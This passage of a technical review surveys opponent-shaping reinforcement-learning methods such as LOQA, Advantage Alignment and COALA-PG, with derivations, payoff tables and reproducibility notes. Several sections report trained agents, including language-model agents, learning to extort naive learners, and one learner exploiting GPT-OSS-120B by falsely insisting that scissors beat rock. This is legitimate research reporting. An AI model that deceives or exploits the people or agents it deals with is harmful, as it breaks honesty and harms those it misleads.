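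LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. But with longer training, the agents cooperated in nearly every round, so they rarely practised retaliating and became less likely to do it. In the Coin Game, two LOQA agents earned about 0.3 per step, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA earned −0.05 and POLA earned −0.03. LOQA took 2 hours to train, compared with 8 for POLA.

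The difference was larger on bigger grids, where a player needs several moves to retaliate. All three LOQA runs met the researchers' strictest standard on grids up to 6×6, and two of the three did on 7×7. POLA and M-FOS never met it on grids larger than 3×3. The comparison favours LOQA somewhat, because Aghajohari and colleagues increased its batch size for these tests but kept the other methods' published settings.

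### From values to a modified advantage

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this idea to a change in one line of a policy-gradient program. They let the learner's probabilities be proportional to $e^{\beta Q^2(s,b)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly its choices follow its values. This $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the entropy weight used for implicit gradients. The learner's score is then

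$$\nabla\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t) = \beta\Big(\nabla Q^2(s_t,b_t) - \sum_b \hat\pi^2(b\mid s_t)\,\nabla Q^2(s_t,b)\Big).$$

The sum does not depend on which action the learner took, and the leader's advantage averages to zero in every situation. The product of the sum and $A^1_t$ therefore also averages to zero, and only $\beta\nabla Q^2(s_t,b_t)$ remains.

The next step applies the policy-gradient formula to the learner's return, but differentiates with respect to the leader's parameters:

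$$\nabla Q^2(s_t,b_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}A^2_k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\Big].$$

$A^2_k$ is the learner's advantage in round $k$. The formula is approximate because it leaves out the leader's action in round $t$ itself. Substituting it into the gradient and collecting the terms for each of the leader's actions gives the shaping term

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\Big(\sum_{t<k}A^1_t\Big)A^2_k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\Big].$$

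This has the same form as the ordinary gradient, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_k\gamma^k A^1_k\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)]$, so the two can share a single modified advantage. The published version is

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

Unlike the derivation above, the published formula discounts older advantages, which limits noise. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma choose at random, the undiscounted sum has a standard deviation of about 11 after 100 rounds, compared with 2.3 at a discount of 0.9. The researchers' program instead divides an undiscounted sum by the number of rounds so far.

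LOLA needs a mixed second derivative because it computes how the leader changes the learner's gradient. In Advantage Alignment, the learner's response depends on values that the leader can differentiate once, without using the learner's parameters. The resulting gradient contains only the leader's own scores, each multiplied by a number. A PPO implementation can therefore replace the ordinary advantage with $A^*_t$ and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

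### Four cases in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both players cooperate half the time, whatever has happened before. With the payoffs used earlier, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, each expects 0.5 per round. The leader's average advantage is +1 in rounds when the learner cooperates and −1 when it defects. In the same way, the learner's average advantage is +1 when the leader cooperates and −1 when it defects. The products are:

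| Learner's last move | Leader's past advantage | Leader's move now | Learner's advantage now | Product | Effect on the leader's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | Cooperate | +1 | +1 | More likely |
| Cooperate | +1 | Defect | −1 | −1 | Less likely |
| Defect | −1 | Cooperate | +1 | −1 | Less likely |
| Defect | −1 | Defect | −1 | +1 | More likely |

Each row pushes the leader to copy the learner's last move, as tit-for-tat does.

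The leader's own advantage averages −½ for cooperating and +½ for defecting, so it favours defecting. After the learner cooperates, the modified advantage of cooperating is $-\tfrac12 + \beta\gamma^2$, so the leader learns to return cooperation only if $\beta\gamma^2$ exceeds one half, which requires $\beta$ above 0.54 at a discount factor of 0.96. After the learner defects, the modified advantage of cooperating is $-\tfrac12-\beta\gamma^2$, so both terms favour retaliating.

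The formula doesn't distinguish good results caused by the learner from those caused by the leader's own choice. If the leader also conditions on its own last move, its past advantage is 0.5 after mutual cooperation but 1.5 after it defected on a cooperating learner. The formula therefore pushes the leader harder to reward a learner it has just exploited. Averaging over the leader's earlier move, as the derivation strictly requires, would give a past advantage of 1 in both cases.

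Duque and colleagues also prove that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, all the actions an agent plays are equally good, so their advantages are zero, and so are the products of those advantages. Mutual defection is one of these equilibria, and agents can leave it only while they still try other moves.

The proof uses advantages averaged over the other player's action, while the formula uses the advantages of joint outcomes, so the result can fail when players randomise. For example, in a repeated game of Chicken, both players get 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Swerving half the time is an equilibrium worth 2 per round to each player. After both swerve, the leader's past advantage is +1. If the leader swerves again, the learner's advantage averages +1.5. The product of these advantages is positive,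 so the update makes the leader more likely to swerve after mutual swerving, which moves it away from the equilibrium.

### Coins, negotiation and apples

Advantage Alignment performed about as well as LOQA in the Coin Game. Unlike LOQA, it also works when actions are continuous, as in a negotiation game that Duque and colleagues adapted. In this game, two players each name a number from 0 to 5 for every item. A player who values an item at $v$ and asks for $p$, while the other asks for $p'$, gets $pv/\max(5, p+p')$. Suppose there are two items, and each player values a different one at 5 and the other at 1. If both players ask for 5 of each item, each earns 3. If each asks for 5 of its preferred item and 1 of the other, each earns 4.33, but a player who alone switches to asking for 5 of both earns 4.67.

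PPO agents learned to ask for the maximum. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated, but other PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation. Their training was unstable, so the researchers evaluated the checkpoint with the best return instead of the last one.

The largest test was Commons Harvest Open, from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent environments. Seven agents, each seeing only part of the map as an image, eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and no other method exceeded 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, which the Melting Pot contest rules allow, so a typical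 run may do worse.

The weight $\beta$ changed what the agents learned. At 0.5, the agents in most runs ate apples as fast as possible. At 1, each agent guarded a bush and chased others away, which gave the best score. At 2, they moved around the bushes and ate only some of the apples, which was best for the group but easy for greedy agents to exploit. Although $\beta$ describes the learner in theory, designers in practice tune it to get the behaviour they want.

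### Language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They replaced the learned critic with a simpler baseline. They started several games from the same random draw and compared each game's return with the average of the others, so that luck in the draw doesn't count as good or bad treatment by the other player. The agents also practised against saved earlier versions of themselves. ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, shapes through repeated interaction rather than through the learner's values.

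One of their games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes coins worth 10 each to its holder and 1 each to the other player. The players exchange messages and then propose a split. They do best by telling the truth and leaving the coins to whoever values them more. The table gives average rewards in self-play over three training runs:

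| | Prisoner's dilemma | Splitting without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No alignment term ($\beta=0$) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| No stored earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No shared-draw baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Mutual cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. The alignment term was necessary in all three games, but it wasn't sufficient in the other two.

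Piche and colleagues then froze the trained agents and let a new learner adapt to them with an ordinary policy gradient. The learner settled on cooperation. When the frozen opponent was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, the learner found ways to exploit it, such as insisting that scissors beat rock. These results are the most direct evidence that a policy trained on effects within a game can also work as a commitment while another agent learns over many games.

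In Trust-and-Split, the method failed in two of eight Qwen runs, which ended in greedy play, and in all three Olmo3 7B runs, which ended up producing malformed text. Too large a $\beta$ can also backfire, because an agent can raise the product of advantages by making its own advantage negative.

The LOQA, Advantage Alignment and language-model papers share several authors, which makes the failed reproductions by Lee and colleagues more of a concern.

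### An investment simulation and a critic that lags behind

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which benefits every company. Investors choose which companies to fund.

Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, even when the PPO investors received extra reward for backing greener companies. The Advantage Alignment agents spent less to reach the same final climate risk, because they spent mainly when risk was rising. PPO agents that maximised everyone's summed reward did well only when there were at most two companies and two investors.

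These results are better evidence about the algorithm than about climate policy. At the simulation's original settings, even extreme incentives to invest in greener companies made little difference, so the researchers made mitigation spending 70 times as effective to create a conflict between private and collective interests. The Advantage Alignment companies also shared one set of parameters, as did the investors, while the PPO agents didn't. The researchers chose whichever arrangement worked better for each method.

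The study also suggests that the cooperation may have little to do with shaping. While agents improve, their critics lag behind and predict returns that are too low, so measured advantages are too high. If $b$ is the resulting average of the accumulated past advantage, the modified advantage contains the term $\beta\gamma b A^2_t$, which rewards the leader for helping the learner regardless of what the learner has done.

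With the study's $\beta$ of 0.2 and discount of 0.9, an error of 0.2 in each advantage gives $b = 1.8$ in a long episode. The leader then weights the learner's advantage at about a third of its own. At $b = 5.6$, it would be maximising the sum of both rewards. The effect disappears once the critics' predictions catch up with the returns, but by then it may have steered the agents away from mutual defection. By the same reasoning, critics would overestimate returns while they are falling, and the leader would learn to harm the other player. The study doesn't measure how much of the cooperation comes from this error.

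### Effects between episodes

Unlike COALA-PG, Advantage Alignment gives an action no credit for rewards in later episodes. Its accumulated sum resets to zero in every episode, so it can miss the value of a commitment that works only through learning between episodes.

Conitzer's table shows this. If an episode is a single round, there are no past advantages and $A^*_t$ is just $A^1_t$. The leader follows its direct term, ends up always playing Up, and earns about 1. The best commitment against a softmax learner with $\beta = 10$ earns 2.27, as in the earlier example with an entropy weight of 0.1. The derivation left out the effect of the leader's action in the same round as the learner's, and so does LOQA. This omission matters less in the prisoner's dilemma, because the leader's cooperation adds 2 to the learner's reward in that round whatever the learner does.

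The softmax model also assumes that the learner responds as soon as its values change. Suppose a gradient learner cooperates 1% of the time and cooperation becomes worth 1 more than defection. The model with $\beta=1$ predicts 73% cooperation at once. A naive learner that adjusts its log-odds with a step size of 1 needs about 110 updates to reach that rate, and a leader that maximizes its summed return would have to count its losses during all of them.

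Advantage Alignment also gives a leader no reason to treat the learner differently in early and late episodes. DUOS did well against the naive learner by changing its policy during the trial, but Advantage Alignment has no term that would credit a leader for doing this.

### Wrong values, and learners that ignore them

Errors in the two advantages have different effects. If the leader overestimates the learner's present advantage by the same amount for each of the leader's actions, the error acts like a baseline and averages out. An error that varies with the leader's action doesn't average out, and if the leader mistakes something the learner dislikes for something it likes, it will punish the learner when it means to reward it. For the leader's own past advantage, even a constant error is harmful, as the lagging critics show.

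The leader needs the learner's rewards, or a good estimate of them, to calculate $A^2_t$. Piche and colleagues' agents have access to each other's advantages during training but not afterwards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) object in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* that such access is often unrealistic and builds some cooperation into the setting. Their agent instead estimates the other player's value by swapping roles in its own value function. It adds this estimate to its own value to learn a cooperative policy, subtracts it to learn a hostile one, and switches between the two depending on how the other player behaves. The swap requires both players to have the same actions and broadly similar incentives, so it wouldn't suit the platform and sellers in the opening example.

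Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that doesn't act on its values can't be shaped this way. Reciprocity still limits the damage from a player that always takes as much as it can. In Trust-and-Split, Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 against greedy agents, which earned 30.0, while unconditional cooperators earned 17.5 against greedy agents. When Advantage Alignment agents played the unconditional cooperators, they earned 44.9 and the cooperators earned 37.1.

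## What agents trained on these gradients learn to do

The gradients in the earlier sections all train the leader to raise its own return. Some leaders trained this way cooperate, while others take nearly everything from the learner. The outcome depends mostly on which agents the leader meets during training and on which agent keeps its policy fixed while the other learns.

### Extorting a naive learner

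Meulemans and colleagues first used exact gradients in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Each policy consisted of five cooperation probabilities. Leaders trained to maximise their summed return against naive learners became extortionate, even when they started from unconditional defection.

A simple extortion policy cooperates with probability $c$ after the learner cooperates and never after the learner defects. A learner that always cooperates gives up 1 and receives $2c$ per round on average, so it earns $2c - 1$ and the leader earns $2 - c$. A learner that always defects earns 0 after the first round. The learner therefore earns more by cooperating if $c$ is above one half.

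| Leader repays cooperation with probability $c$ | Leader earns per round | Learner earns per round | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5/7 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 3 |
| 3/5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 7 |

These policies belong to a family that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012, in which the leader's average payoff is a fixed multiple of the learner's, whatever the learner does. Meulemans and colleagues fitted the family to the policies from 64 training runs, and it matched them far better than it matched 64 random policies.

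Lowering $c$ gives the leader a larger share but leaves the learner less to gain from cooperating, so the learner changes more slowly. A leader whose objective includes the reward from every episode has to balance the larger share against the slower learning.

If the leader always defects, every round after the first follows one in which the learner either cooperated or defected against it. The leader can escape unconditional defection by raising one parameter, its probability of cooperating after the learner cooperated and it defected. A slight increase teaches the learner to cooperate, which benefits the leader in later episodes. Meulemans and colleagues checked numerically that this is the only one of the leader's five cooperation probabilities with a nonzero gradient at unconditional defection.

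### When two extortionate leaders meet

Meulemans and colleagues trained leaders to extort naive learners, then continued the training with the leaders playing each other. The leaders became cooperative, as did a leader trained against a copy of itself.

The simple extortion policies show why. Suppose two leaders repay cooperation with probabilities $c_1$ and $c_2$, never cooperate after the other defects, and both open with cooperation. If $X$ and $Y$ are the expected numbers of times they cooperate, then $X = 1 + c_1Y$ and $Y = 1 + c_2X$. Each cooperative move costs its maker 1 and gives the other 2, so the first leader's total return, without discounting, is

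$$2Y - X = \frac{1 + 2c_2 - c_1}{1 - c_1c_2}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $c_1$ is

$$\frac{(2c_2 - 1)(1 + c_2)}{(1 - c_1c_2)^2},$$

which is positive exactly when $c_2$ is above one half. That is also the condition under which the second leader's policy makes cooperation pay for a learner. So a policy that teaches naive learners to cooperate also teaches another leader to repay cooperation more often.

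If both leaders start at $5/7$, cooperation soon dies out and each earns 3.5 in total. The first leader could raise its return to about 4.05 by moving to $6/7$, or to 5 by always repaying. The second leader has the same incentive, and if both always repay, they cooperate forever.

This change requires further training. In the tournament run by Lee and colleagues, three entrants (M-FOS, Shaper and the team's reconstruction of COALA-PG) had trained only against naive learners, and their networks stayed fixed. When these three played each other, they scored between 1.18 and 1.42 per round, where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

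### Groups that include naive learners

Leaders don't have to learn extortion first if they keep meeting both kinds of opponent. Let $p$ be the weight on naive learners and $\theta'$ the policy of another leader. The gradient in a mixed group is

$$p\,\nabla J_{\text{sum}}(\theta) + (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta J^1(\theta, \theta').$$

The second part is an ordinary policy gradient, with no response term, because the other leader doesn't update during the trial.

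When the leader is close to defecting unconditionally, the first part moves it towards rewarding cooperation. Once the leader is extortionate, the two parts push it in opposite directions. The leader gains by repaying less against a learner that already cooperates, but by repaying more against another extortionate leader. In the exact-gradient experiments, leaders in mixed groups ended up cooperating with each other.

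Groups of only leaders kept defecting. Each leader has only the second part of the gradient, so they train one another as naive learners do, even though each can shape a learner. None of them can observe how its defection changes the others' later policies, because those changes happen between trials.

Even leaders that started with a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation learned to cooperate in a mixed group. They quickly learned to shape naive learners, but took longer to learn to cooperate in the first round because shaping gave them no incentive to do so. After that, cooperation between leaders rose abruptly.

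Tit-for-tat wasn't stable in these groups either, because a leader could teach naive learners faster by departing from it. The resulting policies still cooperated fully with each other. Two players that start by cooperating and always return cooperation never reach an outcome where either defects, so departing from tit-for-tat after a defection doesn't affect play between them.

Meulemans and colleagues then tested recurrent leaders on sampled games. Four leaders played naive learners in 75% of trials and other leaders in the rest, and had to infer from play which kind of opponent they faced. With COALA-PG, which credits an action with its effect on every parallel game, leaders extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. Without naive learners, they failed to cooperate. With the M-FOS rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group defected.

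However, M-FOS leaders learned to cooperate when the other leader used COALA-PG. The COALA-PG leader received 0.850 per round and the M-FOS leader 0.853, where full cooperation gives 1. The M-FOS rule makes it hard to learn how to teach a naive learner, but its error doesn't affect play against other leaders. An M-FOS leader can therefore learn from a partner that already rewards cooperation.

The sampled result needs independent confirmation. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce it, but their reconstruction scored 0.035, below the pass mark of 0.5. A second attempt with the original number of optimiser steps also failed. They may have missed an important detail.

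Meulemans and colleagues found a similar pattern in CleanUp-lite, a game in which players clean a river so that apples will grow. COALA-PG leaders in a mixed group earned more from playing each other than leaders trained with the other rules did. They also shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. Naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so they started each trial as copies of the leaders. Because they were already competent, this mixture is less natural than the one in the prisoner's dilemma.

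### Why LOLA cooperates with a short look-ahead

LOLA agents can learn to cooperate even when the group has no naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues explain this by the same two incentives. Each LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current policy and, after one or two updates, still behaves much like that agent. The gradient therefore includes both the benefit of shaping a learner and the benefit of cooperating with an agent that repays cooperation.

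With many simulated updates, the simulated learner moves far from the other agent's real policy. Each agent then chooses a policy suited to that well-trained learner rather than to the agent it actually faces. Both try to extort each other, neither gives in, and both earn little. This is why cooperation disappeared when Meulemans and colleagues raised the number of simulated updates from 1 to 20 in exact-gradient experiments.

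Low rewards could result from either failed extortion or unconditional defection, so Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy trained with 20 simulated updates and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms, so the frozen policy was extortionate.

They also tried restoring the missing incentive by mixing the LOLA gradient with the ordinary gradient against the other agent's current policy. This raised the rewards of agents with long look-aheads. For a look-ahead of 20 updates, they weighted the LOLA gradient 0.4 and the ordinary gradient 0.6. The ordinary gradient alone usually leads to defection, so the improvement came from the combination. They used different weights for different look-ahead lengths, so the results show that a suitable balance exists but don't provide a general way to find it.

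The number of updates is only a rough measure of look-ahead here, because the researchers used a step size of 10 in the one-update setting and 5 in the others.

An agent that shapes naive learners can itself be shaped by an agent that updates more slowly. LOLA agents update as often as naive learners do, so a COALA-PG leader could watch a LOLA agent learn from start to finish in each trial, then repeat the trial with a fresh copy. The LOLA agent would never see the leader update. Meulemans and colleagues expect the leader would extort the LOLA agent, and didn't run this pairing because they considered it unfair to LOLA.

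### Learners that adapt within an episode

The mixed groups above separate naive learners from leaders and update them on different schedules. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes that division. All its learning agents are recurrent networks that take in the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and update their weights on the same schedule. Each plays half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against an opponent that never learns and has five randomly chosen cooperation probabilities.

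The agents don't know in advance which opponent they face, so they learn to identify it and adjust their play during the episode. This is *in-context learning*, in which the network's behaviour changes with the history it has seen while its weights stay the same.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with either a standard actor-critic algorithm or *predictive policy improvement*. The second method trains a network to predict the agent's own actions, observations and rewards. The agent then simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours actions with higher predicted returns. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other.

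Weis and colleagues split the process into stages to trace the cause. They first trained an agent only against random opponents, and it learned to find a good reply within an episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Finally, they trained two of these extortionate agents against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

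The experiment supports the account of extortion turning into cooperation, but changes what cooperation requires. The leader needs an opponent that adapts, but the opponent can do so without updating its parameters. One agent can also be both leader and learner. It learns by adapting within an episode, while its fixed weights act as a commitment to which the other agent adapts. There are still two speeds of learning, but both occur in the same agent.

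Two further tests show why the random opponents matter. Agents defected when they trained only against other learning agents. They also defected when they were told at the start who their opponent was and, if it was a random opponent, its cooperation probabilities. An agent with that information doesn't need to infer anything from play, so it adapts less and other agents have less to exploit. It can also learn a separate policy for other learning agents, which recreates the all-leader groups that failed to cooperate.

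For predictive policy improvement, the first of these tests also replaced the initial training data with random moves, so it changed more than the set of opponents. The staged experiment was less stable with the actor-critic method, where some pairs of extortionate agents began to cooperate and later went back to defecting. All the results come from the prisoner's dilemma. Several of the researchers also worked on the COALA-PG paper, so this work usefully extends that paper but does not independently replicate it.

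### Shaping between language models

Language models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning behave much like smaller networks in these games. Piche and colleagues trained several open-weight models this way. The models started with cooperative tendencies but became greedy in all three games tested.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* replaced one of two naive learners with a leader. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, and each chose a move by generating a single token. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, played in five parallel games.

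The leader uses its prompt to track changes in the learner. The prompt gives the moves in the previous round and a running count of each outcome since the trial began. If the learner becomes more cooperative, the counts of outcomes in which it cooperated grow faster. The learner's prompt includes only the previous round.

The table gives average payoffs per round after training. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the leader receives 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3.

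| Game | Two naive learners, each | Leader | Learner facing the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first result, the leader earned more than extortion allows. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If the learner always cooperates and the leader cooperates with probability $c$, the learner earns $3c$ and the leader $4-c$. Extortion must leave the learner with at least the 1 it could get by always defecting, so $c$ must be at least one third and the leader can earn at most 3.67. This leader earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10, so the learner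 would have done better by always defecting.

The learner had probably not returned to defecting. The leader first encouraged cooperation and then gradually stopped cooperating itself. By then, a learner that almost always cooperated would have had little experience of defecting. The researchers tested each leader with the learner it had trained alongside, after both had stopped updating, so the 3.96 doesn't show how long the learner would have kept cooperating with further training.

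Leaders earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The researchers also gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes, to see whether the extra information explained the leader's success. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still earned 1.00. But the count restarted with each episode, so the test doesn't rule out an advantage from remembering the whole trial.

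In Chicken, the player with the extra counts got its preferred outcome in 80% of runs. When the researchers changed the other player's action labels, which also changed its initial tendencies, the player with the extra counts got the worse outcome every time. The leader trained on whole trials won against both kinds of opponent.

The setting is much simpler than most uses of language models. The researchers tested one small model on games with two actions, and the players couldn't talk or reason in text before moving.

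### More than two players

Adding players makes it harder for a leader to reward the one who cooperated. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises every other player's by 2, and a leader cooperates only if all $K$ learners did so in the previous round. If each of the other learners cooperates half the time, one learner's cooperation leads the leader to cooperate with probability $1/2^{K-1}$. The learner's expected gain from the leader's response is 2 with one learner, 1 with two and 0.5 with three, but it always loses 1 by cooperating. The leader could instead cooperate whenever one particular learner did, but the other learners would receive the same benefit without cooperating.

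Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, tested groups of three to five players in four games. A single Shaper leader usually raised the group's total payoff above what naive learners achieved alone, and usually outperformed LOLA. The improvement shrank as they added players. In every three-player game, the leader exploited the others.

The best number of leaders depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were leaders. When leaders were a majority, they exploited the few remaining learners so much that the total fell. In Snowdrift, one cooperator is enough to clear the road for everyone. More leaders helped in this game because they could more easily push a naive learner into doing the work.

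Leaders did worse in games that require several cooperators. The games were a Stag Hunt in which more than half the group must cooperate and a tragedy of the commons in which a shared resource survives only if enough players contribute to protecting it. Two leaders succeeded in the three-player versions, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but larger groups didn't coordinate. The training method selected whole groups of leaders together, which should have made it easier for them to learn to help each other.

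Difficulty depends on more than the number of players. The commons game needs at least three cooperators in both its four-player and five-player versions. If everyone chooses at random, at least three players cooperate 31% of the time in the four-player version and 50% of the time in the five-player version, so learners in the larger group are more likely to discover the benefit by chance.

Advantage Alignment also extends to larger groups. In the version Duque and colleagues used for their investment simulation, the leader adds a shaping term for each other player. Every term uses the same measure of how well the leader has recently done, so after a good period the leader becomes more inclined to help everyone, including players who contributed nothing to it.

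Larger groups may need a way to direct rewards and punishments at individuals. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tested ten agents in a donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own reward to help another. Agents using its method, COOPER, judge others from direct experience and gossip, and the method outperformed LOLA and another shaping method. Through gossip, a player who refuses to help can lose the help of agents it has never met, a mechanism that shaping methods relying only on direct play lack.

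### What the learner gets out of it

The total payoff can rise while the learner's own payoff falls, so the learner's payoff has to be compared separately. In Stag Hunt, the language-model learner's payoff rose from 1.30 to 3.96 because two naive learners usually settled on hunting hare, while the leader got both players to hunt stag. Both players want the same outcome in this game, so the leader only has to solve a coordination problem. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the learner gained because the leader's own payoffs directly favored mutual cooperation.

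The researchers also considered a leader that weights both players' payoffs equally. In any single round, this leader does best by cooperating whatever the learner does, and the learner then does best by defecting. A leader that gives weight to the learner's payoff may therefore still need to retaliate to bring about mutual cooperation.

When interests conflict, how much the learner earns depends on the leader's method. In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, the naive learner earned 2.60 per round against a version of LOLA, 1.93 against COALA-PG, 1.57 against Shaper and 1.08 against M-FOS, all more than the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. It earned only 0.90 against DUOS, whose learned update rule changes the leader's policy after each episode.

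A learner could protect itself from such losses by using an algorithm with a regret guarantee, but this might prevent it from cooperating. In the language-model prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns at least 1 in every round, so a learner with low regret over its individual moves would average at least about 1, far above 0.10. But defecting also earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the leader does in that round, so each cooperative move adds 1 to the learner's regret, even if the leader would have rewarded it in the next round. The guarantee would therefore rule out the lasting cooperation that earned the learner 2.86 in the modified game.
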